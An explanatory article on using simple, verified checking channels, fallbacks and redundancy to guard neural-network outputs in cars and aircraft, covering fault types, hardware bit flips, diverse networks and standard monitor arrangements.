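# Redundant trusted channels for checking neural network outputs in safety-critical systems

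## What a trusted checking channel is and what its labels mean

A trusted checking channel is a simple, heavily verified piece of equipment that runs beside a more capable but less well-understood one, tests that equipment's outputs, and blocks those that fail. Aircraft have used such arrangements since Concorde. Engineers now see them as a way to use neural networks in safety-critical systems, where a failure can kill people. Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and nobody can show that the network in such a system is always right.

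Imagine a car with automated steering. A camera feeds a neural network, and many times a second the network outputs an angle for the front wheels. A second computer, with its own speed sensor, runs a few hundred lines of code that its developers have proved correct against a written specification. From the proposed angle δ and the speed v, this small program calculates the sideways acceleration that the turn would produce, roughly

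$$a = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{L}$$

where L is the distance between the axles. If a comes to more than 3 m/s², the angle never reaches the steering motor. The wheels stay at the last accepted angle and an ordinary brake controller stops the car. With 2.7 metres between the axles, the limit allows about 18 degrees at 5 metres per second and only half a degree at 30.

A *channel* is a chain of sensing, computing and output that performs a function or checks one. Here the camera and network form the *primary channel*, and the speed sensor and small program form the *checking channel*. The *switch* is the logic that either passes the angle on or calls for the brakes, and the brake controller is the *fallback*. A *missed detection* occurs when the checking channel passes an unsafe output. For example, it passes a gentle drift into oncoming traffic because the drift involves hardly any sideways acceleration.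 A *false alarm* occurs when it rejects a manoeuvre that the tyres could have managed, as it may with a sharp swerve around a child.

Engineers call the general method *run-time assurance*. It keeps a system safe during operation by monitoring a function that they cannot fully verify and overriding it when necessary. The monitored function, or primary, can be a person rather than a computer. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who blacked out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system required only the aircraft's state and a manoeuvre that would still work, not the reason the pilot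 had failed to pull up.

### Why a large network resists certification

Developers of conventional software write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, trace the code back to the requirements, and test the result. They cannot trace requirements this way in a large neural network, because training sets millions of numerical weights and no particular group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian at dusk". *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learning components in aviation, and no agreed way to demonstrate that such a component has reached a given level of assurance. The paper mentions one group that claimed to have a method for determining failure rates but withheld how it worked.

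Testing does not fill the gap. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, which is small by current standards, holds 154,587 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 372,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can list the realistic ones either. Ordinary software also has enormous input spaces, but a tester can read the code, see that one branch treats all speeds above some limit alike, and cover that branch with a few tests. Nobody can find such groupings by reading the weights of a large network.

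The safety targets make testing harder. Civil aviation requires that a failure with catastrophic consequences be "extremely improbable", which engineers interpret as a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. A test also helps only if someone notices the error. Melliar-Smith (1983) observed in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, that after many system failures, investigators found that earlier tests had triggered the same fault but nobody had recognised the wrong result.

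Researchers have proved safety properties of some network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. With a checking channel, the developers verify the small program and the fallback instead of the network. That work does not grow with the size of the network and does not have to be repeated after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues add that the method should increase confidence in a system, but that the designer still needs some confidence in the primary controller. If the network in the car were wrong every minute instead of once a year, the brakes would engage so often that the car would be useless, and the checking channel would have half a million chances a year to miss an error.

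### Where the idea came from

Two lines of engineering led to the modern arrangement. One began in software with the *recovery block*, which Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace to a 1975 paper from their group at Newcastle. A recovery block holds several versions of a routine and one acceptance test. The computer runs the preferred version and then the test. If the result fails, the computer restores the data to their state before the routine started and tries the next version. If every version fails, the block reports an error to the program that called it.

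Melliar-Smith passed on a suggestion from NASA staff that is close to using a trusted channel to check a neural network. Flight-control programs validated at great expense would be simple and safe but poor in ride comfort and fuel economy, so engineers would want to improve them. They could keep the validated version and its acceptance test aboard permanently, and use each improved version only as the first one to try.

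The accepted result is then only as reliable as the test, as one of the report's examples shows. The example sorts a list of numbers and accepts the result if the numbers are in order and their sum has not changed. If a faulty routine receives 3, 1, 2 and returns 2, 2, 2, the test passes, because the output is in order and the sum is still 6. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) also uses sorting as its example and prevents this error. Verified software lets a fast, unproven sorting program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that they are in order. If the fast program fails the check or exceeds its time limit, a slow, proven program does the sorting. The answer is therefore correct whatever program is used as the fast one, and the user never waits much longer than the slow program would take.

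The other line of development was in avionics hardware. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes flight-control computers that each have two channels. The command channel moves a control surface, and the monitoring channel runs alongside it with different software. When their results differ significantly, relays disconnect the computer from the actuators. Concorde's autopilot computers already worked this way.

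In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes a system robust, and offered simplicity as the better foundation. According to Crenshaw (2008), the paper describes an architecture that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. This became known as the *Simplex architecture*. Steering is harder to check than sorting because nobody can tell in the moment whether a steering command is *correct*. Simplex checks a weaker condition, that the fallback controller could still keep the system safe after the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, mature after more than 25 years of use. While the sophisticated controller flies, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

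### Assurance levels

An *assurance level* is the rigour of development that a standard requires of a component. Civil aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs), from A, the most demanding, to E. Road vehicles use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), and industry and railways use safety integrity levels (SILs). A component whose failure would have worse consequences gets a higher level, which requires more reviews, tests and documentation from the developer.

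Fenn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of requirement for an aircraft function: a numerical one, in failures per hour, and an assurance one, which addresses systematic errors through the rigour of the development process. Nobody can derive a failure rate from an assurance level. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, whereas a programming mistake is present from the first day and has no effect until a particular input triggers it.

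Levels matter here because one system can combine components with different levels. In an established aviation pattern, the monitor meets DAL A and the complicated function it monitors meets only DAL C. Sha describes an example from conventional software in which a Level C flight guidance system issues commands to a Level A autopilot. It is unclear whether a neural network could replace the Level C component, because even Level C calls for evidence that developers do not yet have an agreed way to produce for a network.

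### Reliability, safety, integrity and availability

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a checking channel can improve one while damaging another. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, give the definitions that most of the field follows. Reliability is continuity of correct service. Availability is readiness for correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system. ("Safety integrity" in the industrial standards is a different notion, closer to how far one can count on a safety function to work when called upon.)

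The steering car with an over-strict limit brakes at every bend, so it is safe, at least on an empty road, but hardly available. Removing the checking channel would raise availability and lower safety. Airbus faced the same conflict and resolved it differently for different equipment. On the A310, the electrical system moved only slats, flaps and spoilers. A runaway surface was generally catastrophic, but losing a function only gave the crew more work, so the designers could let the system switch itself off. On the A320, the electrical system controls all the surfaces, so switching off was no longer acceptable. Traverse and colleagues describe two separate measures in the resulting design: monitored pairs of channels to prevent erroneous signals, and many such pairs so that one is always left.

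### Reliable, and still wrong

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines reliability in its dependability vocabulary, IEC 60050-192, as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given interval and under given conditions (Electropedia, *reliability*, 2015). The word can also mean the probability of performing as required between two moments (Electropedia, *reliability, measure*). If failures occur at a constant rate λ, this probability over a time t is e^(−λt), so a computer with one failure per 100,000 hours has a 99 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure.

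What counts as working "as required" depends on the specification, which may be wrong. Suppose the specification for the car's checking program lists the speed signal as kilometres per hour, but the sensor sends metres per second. The program divides the signal by 3.6, so at 30 metres per second it calculates with 8.3 and underestimates the sideways acceleration by a factor of 13. It therefore accepts a wheel angle of more than six degrees at motorway speed. That turn would require a sideways acceleration of about 4 g, and ordinary tyres can hold only about 1 g. The program never crashes or misses a deadline, and a duplicate on a second processor gives identical results, so an engineer counting failures over 10,000 hours would find none.

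That channel is reliable if the requirement is the written specification. Avižienis and colleagues would disagree, because they judge failure against what the system is for, and they accept that people may recognise such a failure only by its consequences. Reliability figures for electronics nearly always use the narrower reading, based on the specification. Doran and Veljanovska (2024) also use it in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, where they adopt the IEC's terms and aim to have selected calculations in a network come out correctly and on time even if, say, radiation flips a bit. To save computing power, they protect only some of the network's layers, where they repeat each operation and compare the results. This helps protect against faulty hardware but not against a *learned-function error*, a wrong output that the network computes exactly as trained,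 because repeating the calculation gives the same wrong output.

When a supplier calls a channel reliable, the evidence will be component failure rates, experiments with injected faults, or hours in service, none of which shows whether the channel performs the right check.

### Trusted, trustworthy, high-assurance, certified

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, so calling a component "trusted" does not imply that it is reliable. The acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. On their account, the less provision a system has for a component's failure, the more that component is trusted. An engineer can therefore identify the trusted parts of the car from the wiring diagram alone. Nothing checks the checking program, the switch or the brakes, so all three are trusted, even if they were poorly made.

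Calling something "trustworthy" adds the claim that depending on it is justified. That claim needs evidence that fits the particular use, such as proofs, tests, failure analysis and years of service under similar conditions. There is good reason to trust the 747's control laws in a large airliner, but none to trust them in a helicopter. A trustworthy system can still fail. Avižienis and colleagues count a system as dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

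"High-assurance" describes the amount of evidence. Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that a system functions as intended. For a small enough program, the evidence may be a complete proof, and some analysts also consider the probability that such a channel is perfect. But a proof only compares a program with its specification, so the program with the wrong speed units would pass. Melliar-Smith listed the assumptions behind testing, proof and recovery blocks and found only one common to all three, that the specification is right. High assurance also does not imply good performance. Bubble sort, the backup for a faster program in Sha's example, is easy to prove correct but slow on long lists.

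A certificate is narrower than any of these. Certification determines whether a system conforms to a set of criteria for systems of its class, so a claim of certification is meaningful only if it states the standard, level, version and intended use. The evidence for the claim is the certificate together with its stated limits. Even if a supplier sells a processor or an operating system certified to the highest level, a checking channel built on it and the car that uses the channel each need their own safety case.

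### Independent and diverse

Two channels are independent if neither can make the other fail and no single cause can bring down both. Avižienis and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, from total dependence to complete independence. Evidence for independence comes from searching for things the channels share, such as a power supply, a sensor, a clock, a compiler, or a paragraph in the specification. An organisation chart showing two separate teams is weak evidence. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities requires statistical independence, a much stronger property than physical separation. The label "independent" therefore doesn't justify assuming that two channels that each fail once in a thousand hours will fail together once in a million.

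An acceptance test helps much less when it shares design errors with the program it checks. In a simplified form of Melliar-Smith's analysis, a program gives wrong results with probability f because of scattered coding slips and with probability F because of design errors that the test shares. If the test misses a fraction g of the slips, it reduces the probability that a wrong result gets through from about f + F to about gf + F. With f at 1 in 10,000, F at 1 in 100,000 and a test that catches 99 per cent of the slips, that probability falls only tenfold. Melliar-Smith expected a smaller improvement in flight control, where thorough validation would already have removed most of the slips and left mainly the shared errors. A neural network should gain more from a check, because f is large to begin with and a conventional checking program does not share the network's training, though it may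 well use the same camera.

Diversity means that the channels do the same job with different designs. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical channels can tolerate random hardware failures, but a repeatable design fault affects every copy, so only a separate design helps. Two identical computers in separate bays are therefore independent but not diverse. Airbus uses two types of flight-control computer, one simpler than the other, with different processors, software and functional specifications. On one A320 flight, the temperature rose after an air-conditioning failure, and the aircraft lost both computers of one type. Traverse and colleagues regard this as proof that the dissimilarity was worthwhile.

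They also report that as the number of component suppliers shrinks, two design teams who choose parts without consulting each other are increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore has the teams agree in advance to choose different parts. Even teams with different designs can build the same fault into their code if they work from the same faulty specification.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

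"Fail-safe" describes how a system fails, not how often. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all, to an acceptable extent, minor. A *fail-silent* system stops producing output when it fails. To support the fail-safe label, a developer identifies the ways each part can break and shows, by analysis and by injecting faults, that each one leads to a harmless state. The label therefore assumes that such a state exists. For a hospital morphine pump, it may be "off". For the car, it is a standstill, which is harmless in a car park but much less so in the fast lane. An airliner at cruising height has no such state, so a flight-control computer can safely go silent only if another one takes over.

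A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a failure. Anyone who uses the term should specify which function, how well, for how long and after how many failures. Traverse and colleagues report that four computers on the A340-600 can control pitch and that one is enough. Three would meet the safety objectives, and the fourth lets an airline take off with one already out of order. A claim that a system is fail-operational rests on tests with each element disabled in turn. The system may still perform less well after a failure, and adding copies of the same program does not protect against an error in that program.

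In a checked neural network, these two labels usually apply to different parts. Rejecting an output makes the primary channel fail-silent. The vehicle as a whole then depends on the fallback, which must work at that moment, perhaps after months without being used.

### Qualifier: a block, not a quality

Doran and Veljanovska use *qualifier* to name a component, a reliably executed test whose result confirms or withholds one particular output of a network. In their example, a network classifies traffic signs and the qualifier examines the outline of the sign. If the network outputs "stop" and the outline is an octagon, the system treats the classification as confirmed. The system accepts a no-parking classification without this test because Doran and Veljanovska do not consider that sign safety-critical.

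A block is called a qualifier because of its position in the design, whether or not it is trustworthy or certified. It may be independent of the network, or only partly independent if it works on the same image. Its confirmation covers only what it tests, in this case that the object in the picture has eight sides.

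## Listing the faults the channels must handle

Designers start by listing what can go wrong, because a check that catches one fault can miss others. For example, an octagon test can catch a round sign that the network has classified as a stop sign, but not a frozen camera or an answer that arrives after the car has crossed the junction. Designers usually build the list by taking each signal in the design and going through a fixed set of prompts.

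Fenn and colleagues describe one such set, the five *guidewords* of a method called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design. For the wheel angle in the steering car, they might give this list:

- Omission: no angle arrives.
- Commission: an angle arrives when it should not, for instance while the driver is steering by hand.
- Early: the angle for a bend arrives before the car has reached the bend.
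- Late: the angle comes from an image half a second old. At 30 metres per second, the car has moved 15 metres since then.
- Value: the angle arrives on time and is wrong.

Omission is a loss of output. The other four faults are kinds of erroneous output, which is usually harder to detect. A timer can show that no angle has arrived, but a wrong angle can look like a correct one. Fenn and colleagues expect this to be true of systems with neural networks too, and they use a backup for lost output and a monitor for erroneous output.

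The guidewords describe symptoms, but the list also has to cover causes. A flipped bit, a bug in a file converter and an unfamiliar road scene can all produce the same wrong angle, yet each needs a different defence.

### Hardware faults

Radiation, voltage fluctuations, heat and ageing can all flip a bit in a chip (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026, *RAPID-DNN*). The harm depends on which bit flips. Suppose a network stores a weight of 3 in eight bits, as 00000011. Flipping the last bit gives 2, which hardly matters. Flipping the second bit from the left gives 67, and flipping the first, which carries the sign, gives −125.

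Chips for neural networks often do their arithmetic in a grid of small units that multiply and add. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated such a grid, flipped one bit in a random register at a random moment, and compared the network's answer with that of a fault-free run. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the classification. Flips in the 32-bit registers that accumulate running totals changed it more often, because those registers hold larger numbers for longer. These flips changed the answer in up to about 25 per cent of trials for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. For LeNet, a small image network with more internal redundancy, the worst figure was 2.5 per cent on the same digits but 30 per cent on colour photographs. The researchers attribute this difference to LeNet's accuracy,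 which was 98.6 per cent on the digits but only 70.8 per cent on the photographs, so a smaller disturbance could change its decisions on the photographs.

These percentages apply once a flip has happened. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit, where radiation is far stronger than on the ground. At that rate, a network with 60 million 8-bit weights would have one flip roughly every four days if its memory had no error correction.

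Permanent defects can corrupt results without warning. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, used more than three million simulator hours to test a model of a data-centre graphics processor, forcing one point in the circuit at a time to stay at 0 or 1. About 28,000 test runs hung or raised an error. Another 25,000 finished normally with wrong results, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect gave no warning. Software often screens for infinities and the special code for "not a number", but these made up only 1.01 per cent of the corrupted values. Half of the corrupted values were zero, which can be a valid output, such as a steering angle.

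These results also weaken the case for some low-overhead defences. Tedeschi and colleagues describe *clipping*, which cuts any intermediate value back to the range that engineers recorded in normal operation. Clipping limits the huge numbers that a flipped high bit can produce, but it misses values wrongly set to zero, because zero lies inside almost any normal range. Tung and colleagues also found that fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit, whereas the experiments of Debnath and Jonckers flip exactly one at a time. Single flips may be a reasonable model of the effect of a passing particle, but they are a poor model of a worn-out chip. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) adds that simulated flips in weights cannot reproduce a flip in the program counter, which sends the chip to the wrong instruction.

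### Faults in code, timing and sensors

After a network is trained, several programs export, convert and compile it before it runs in a vehicle, and any of them can change it. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Jajal and colleagues, who identified systematic failures in converters for ONNX, a common file format for networks. *Workflow for Safe-AI* (Veljanovska and Doran, 2025) proposes two validators to detect such faults. One compares the model file before and after training and reports an error if anything except the weights has changed. The other checks that a model still has its original structure after a tool has split it between a reliable processor and an ordinary one. Both compare only structure, so they would probably not detect a converter fault that corrupted only the weights.

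A network can also compute the right answer too slowly. On small boards, the main processor and the graphics processor often share one memory bus, so an unrelated program can delay the network. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) proposes an acceptance test for such a board that requires, among other things, 99 per cent of results to arrive within 100 milliseconds. At ten results a second, that condition alone would allow one late result every ten seconds on average. The usual defence is a *watchdog timer*, which triggers the fallback when a result misses its deadline. The timer catches every late result, but a slow network will repeatedly send the car into its fallback.

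Sensor faults originate outside the network. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the same image, the network will correctly compute the angle for a stretch of road that the car has already left. A counter in each image shows when the camera has frozen. Mud on the lens is harder to detect and may require a second sensor.

### Learned-function errors

The remaining class, learned-function errors, has several causes. The network may generalise poorly and fail on an ordinary image that resembles thousands in its training data, such as a stop sign half in shadow. The input may show something unlike anything in that data, such as an overturned lorry. Somebody may also have designed the input to fool the network, for example by putting stickers on a sign.

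Any of these errors can come with high confidence, so rejecting low-confidence answers removes only some of them. When Doran and Reif (2020) tried this on handwritten digits in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, it slightly reduced wrong answers but increased rejected ones. They also point out that most classifiers have no output for "don't know". A digit network given a picture of a cat will return a digit. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but Fenn and colleagues note that many such detectors are themselves learned.

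The table compares common measures across the five classes. A "conventional test" here is a check by ordinary software, such as checking that sideways acceleration stays within the limit.

| Measure | Hardware | Code and toolchain | Learned function | Timing | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the calculation on one processor | Brief faults only | No | No | No, and adds delay | No |
| Two identical copies, compared | Detects | No | No | Detects one late copy | No |
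| Three identical copies, majority vote | Corrects one bad copy | No | No | Covers for one late copy | No |
| Differently built networks, compared | Detects | If the tools differ | Some | Detects one late network | Only with separate sensors |
| Clipping to the normal range | Very large values | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Comparing model files | No | Changed structure | No | No | No |
| Watchdog timer | Hangs | Hangs | No | Yes | Missing images |
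| Conventional test of the output | If the result fails the test | If the result fails the test | If the result fails the test | Only with a deadline | Only with its own sensor |

### What three copies can and cannot do

Suppose that three computers run the same network on the same image and a voter passes on whatever at least two of them output. Each computer has a probability p of a hardware error on any one image, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if at least two computers err together. That happens with probability

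$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

When p is 1 in 10,000, P is about 3 in 100 million, so triplication makes hardware errors more than 3,000 times rarer.

Now suppose the network also misreads 1 image in 1,000 because of what it learned. All three computers run the same weights on the same image, so they all make the same mistake and the vote is unanimous. Using three computers instead of one therefore lowers the error rate only from about 11 images in 10,000 to about 10.

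The calculation also assumes that the voter never fails. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, warn that a failure in a single voter can make the whole system fail. If the voter fails once in a million images, the hardware error rate cannot fall below one in a million, however reliable the computers are.

### Lockstep, repetition and rollback

The standard way to catch hardware errors in a small controller is *lockstep* processing. Two processors execute the same instructions at the same time, or within a clock cycle or two of each other, and a comparator compares what they put on the bus. If the outputs differ, for example because one processor fetches an instruction from a different address, the comparator flags an error. Doran and Veljanovska give anti-lock brakes as an example. The unit generally resets after an error, which in effect hands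 control back to the driver. Lockstep remains the dominant mechanism for ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026).

Comparing the outputs of two processors can reveal an error but not which processor made it, so the system has to stop or try again. With three processors, it can carry on. A cheaper option is to run the same calculation twice on one processor. This catches errors from particle strikes, which are unlikely to hit the same step twice, but a permanent defect can corrupt both runs identically. Repetition also at least doubles the computing time, which can cause timing faults.

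Resetting a graphics processor is too drastic when only one of its 128 arithmetic units has made an error. Doran and Veljanovska turn instead to *checkpoint and rollback*, a familiar technique in large computing clusters. The program saves its state at intervals and compares the redundant results at each checkpoint. If they differ, it returns to the last good state and repeats the work. Errors cannot spread past a checkpoint, but repeating the work takes time, and a permanent fault could make the program roll back indefinitely. More frequent checkpoints leave less work to repeat but require more comparisons.

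Tedeschi and colleagues designed Safe-NEureka, a satellite chip whose arithmetic grid divides into two halves that either share the work or both do all of it. Duplicating the work cut faulty executions by 96 per cent in simulated fault tests. It also reduced throughput by 48 per cent and energy efficiency by 53 per cent, and the extra circuitry made the chip 15 per cent larger. The two halves run slightly out of step, so a single disturbance is less likely to produce the same error in both. *Strix* (2026) avoids full duplication by placing safeguards only where an analysis of the chip's workloads shows they matter, and reports overheads of 8.7 per cent in area and 16.8 per cent in power.

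### Identical and different networks

Identical copies of a network share every learned-function error, so an obvious next step is to compare different networks. According to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes using several different networks and a vote for safety functions. How well this works depends on how often the networks make the same mistake.

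Doran and Reif ran their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They first presented one image to the same network 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They therefore saw no point in testing a pair of identical networks, which could reveal only random hardware errors.

They then paired networks that differed in design or numerical precision, and accepted an answer only when both agreed. Two convolutional networks that differed only in precision were wrong on 42 and 49 of the 10,000 test images. They gave the same wrong digit on 21 images, about a hundred times the 0.2 images on which both would be expected to be wrong if their errors were independent. They also disagreed on 46 images, which a real system would have to hand to a fallback.

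A greater difference in design helped only a little. When Doran and Reif paired the better of these two networks with an older, fully connected type, the two agreed on a wrong digit 17 times and disagreed on 152 images. A pair of fully connected networks did worst, with 112 shared errors. Some digits are presumably so badly written that almost any network misreads them.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends ensembles, arguing that their members make independent errors. The MNIST results contradict this assumption, at least for these small networks on this simple task. Comparing different networks halved the undetected errors, a useful reduction but much smaller than multiplying the error rates would predict.

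Doran and Reif also rotated the eleven images of the digit 8 that one network had misread. Each became recognisable at some angle, ten of them at about 340 degrees. In use, though, nobody would know which images to rotate or how far.

### The single protected channel and the hybrid network

The same research group, at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, later used something other than a neural network to check the network. In *An Early-Stage Workflow Proposal for the Generation of Safe and Dependable AI*, Doran and Veljanovska apply the *single protected channel pattern*, an established design for bringing data from unreliable sensors into reliable systems. The data comes in through one channel, and a validator on that channel accepts or rejects it. Doran and Veljanovska treat the neural network as another unreliable source. The safety argument then rests on the validator, so developers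 can train the network with ordinary tools not qualified for safety work, such as PyTorch. The proposal suits applications in which only a few classes need reliable identification, such as inspecting industrial parts by shape.

Their hybrid network for stop signs applies the pattern, with the qualifier block as the validator. In the simplest version, the qualifier processes the camera image in parallel with the network. The hybrid version saves computation by sharing the first step between them. It uses AlexNet, an image network whose first layer passes 96 small filters over the picture. Doran and Veljanovska replaced one of these with a Sobel filter, a fixed grid of numbers that picks out edges by responding strongly where brightness changes sharply. The resulting edge image goes both to the rest of the network and to the qualifier.

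The qualifier traces the outline of the sign and measures the distance from the centre to each point along it. Plotted on a graph, these distances form eight peaks for an octagon, one for each corner. A method called symbolic aggregate approximation (SAX) then divides the graph into equal stretches, averages each one and replaces the average with a letter according to its height. A program can compare the resulting short string with the string for an octagon using little computation, and an assessor can follow every step.

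The geometry leaves little room for error because a corner of a regular octagon is only 8 per cent farther from the centre than the middle of a side. AlexNet's first layer normally moves its filters four pixels at a time, which shrinks a picture 227 pixels wide to 55. Even if the sign fills the frame, its corners are then only about two pixels farther from the centre than the middles of its sides. Doran and Veljanovska call the original image size "barely acceptable" for recognising edges reliably.

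Only the Sobel filter needs to run redundantly within the network. The program performs each multiplication twice and compares the products, and it can do the same for additions. If the products differ, it rolls back and repeats only that operation. An error counter rises with each failure and falls by one with each success, and the program stops when the count passes a ceiling. Correct operations can therefore cancel one stray error but not two in a row. Doran and Veljanovska tested a version in which both multiplications ran in ordinary software on a desktop computer, where a permanent defect could have given the same wrong product twice.

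To test whether the fixed filter would make the network worse, Doran and Veljanovska trained AlexNet on German traffic signs and replaced the first of the 96 filters with the Sobel filter. Accuracy stayed essentially the same. They then tried each of the other positions, and the network's confidence in the stop sign varied considerably depending on which filter they replaced. They also inserted the Sobel filter before training and set TensorFlow, the training software, to keep it unchanged. TensorFlow still altered it slightly, so they had to restore it after each round. A comparison of structure would miss this kind of small toolchain fault. Accuracy again did not suffer, but they could not tell whether having the filter there during training had helped the network.

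The timings come from an early prototype. TensorFlow computes AlexNet's whole first layer in 0.05 seconds, while the group's Python program took 301.91 seconds with single multiplications and 648.87 seconds with double ones. Most of the slowness comes from Python, so the useful figure is the ratio of 2.15 between the two runs. The design needs to protect only one of the 96 filters, so the overhead should be small once the group moves the calculation to dedicated hardware, as it plans to. The shape test took another 1.942 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 27 metres.

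The work shows that a network can share its first layer with a conventional check without losing accuracy, and that protecting this shared part takes roughly twice the arithmetic. But Doran and Veljanovska injected no faults, so nobody knows how many hardware errors the scheme would catch. They also give no rate of missed detections or false alarms for the octagon test, which would have to handle signs that are dirty, tilted or half hidden by a branch. In the workflow proposal, they acknowledge that an exhaustive analysis is still to be done.

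A larger gap is that the qualifier tests only the answer "stop", so it protects only against reports of a stop sign that is not there. Missing a real one is usually the worse error for a driver. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a no-parking sign, the system accepts that answer untested. A designer could close the gap by having the system also raise an alarm whenever the qualifier finds an octagon and the network reports something else. The shape test would then have to run on every image, and wrongly detected octagons would cause false alarms.

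## Choosing how the channels are arranged

Once designers have a list of faults, they decide how to connect the primary channel, the checking channel and the fallback. Engineers usually call the checking channel a *monitor* in this context, and the names of the standard arrangements use that term. The choice depends mainly on whether the system is safe when it outputs nothing, whether a fallback exists, whether designers can specify the check without solving the network's own task, and how much interruption is tolerable.

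### Four questions

The danger of a channel losing its output can change within minutes. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, describe a "Smart Eye", a paper design in which neural networks find runway lights and markings in fog to help the pilot decide whether to keep descending. If it finds nothing, the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. Forsberg and colleagues rate that loss as minor at the decision height, where the pilot must either have certain lights or markings in view or abandon the landing. They rate it as major below that height and hazardous in the last 100 feet. They rate matching a light to the wrong place on the ground as catastrophic, because the pilot cannot detect the error and may follow the guidance into terrain. The Smart Eye may therefore lose its output at most once in 1,000 flight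 hours early in the approach and once in 10 million near the ground, and it may show a wrong match at most once in a billion. With made-up but plausible failure rates, a single unit met every limit on lost output except the one near the ground, so the design has a second unit on standby.

If a system cannot safely stop producing output, it needs a fallback that works in every situation where the primary channel might fail, though the fallback can be less capable than the network. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design for automated vehicles in which a simpler perception system without AI takes over when a monitor finds objects unlike those in the training data.

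The hardest question is whether checking the output is easier than producing it. It is easier in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), where the network estimates how much charge a battery holds. The worst result of a bad estimate is thermal runaway, in which the battery overheats uncontrollably, and a monitor can guard against that using voltage and temperature, without knowing the correct charge. The paper adds that a monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode, or some of the safety requirements stay with the network. A monitor that prevents fires might still accept an estimate so high that the car runs out of charge on a motorway. Checking for missed pedestrians is harder because the monitor has to detect pedestrians too. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) lists as a potential problem for the whole approach that the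 monitor and fallback may be no easier to verify than the network.

How readily a monitor should step in depends on how many needless interruptions the system can tolerate. Suppose that each of three sensor channels reports an obstacle that isn't there in 1 of 1,000 situations, misses a real one equally often, and errs independently of the others. If any one report triggers the brakes, the car brakes needlessly in about 3 of 1,000 situations and misses a real obstacle in 1 of a billion. If braking requires two reports, both rates are about 3 in a million. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends majority voting for this reason. It describes a similar rule in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which switches to a fallback path when at least two sensor channels indicate that a safety constraint has been violated.

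### The standard arrangements

| Arrangement | Data flow | Faults covered | Availability | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Sensor, network, actuator | None | That of the network | Functions with more than minimal safety requirements |
| Monitored channel | A monitor can block the network's output | Wrong or late outputs that fail the test | Lower, since every rejection stops the function | Functions that must not go silent |
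| Backup channel | The network hands over when it detects its own failure | Mainly missing outputs | Higher | Trusting a network to notice its wrong answers |
| Monitor with backup | A monitor switches from the network to a conventional function | Missing outputs, and wrong or late ones that fail the test | The function continues, often in reduced form | Ignoring hazards of the handover |
| Run-time assurance wrapper | Trusted inputs feed monitors, and a verified switch selects the network or a fallback | As above, plus unsuitable inputs and unsafe vehicle states | Depends on false alarms and on the fallbacks | Adding monitors until nobody can verify the wrapper |
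| Self-checking pair | Two different networks with different sensors, and a comparator that blocks disagreements | Most hardware faults, and learned-function errors that the two do not share | Lower, since harmless disagreements also stop the function | Using two copies of one network |

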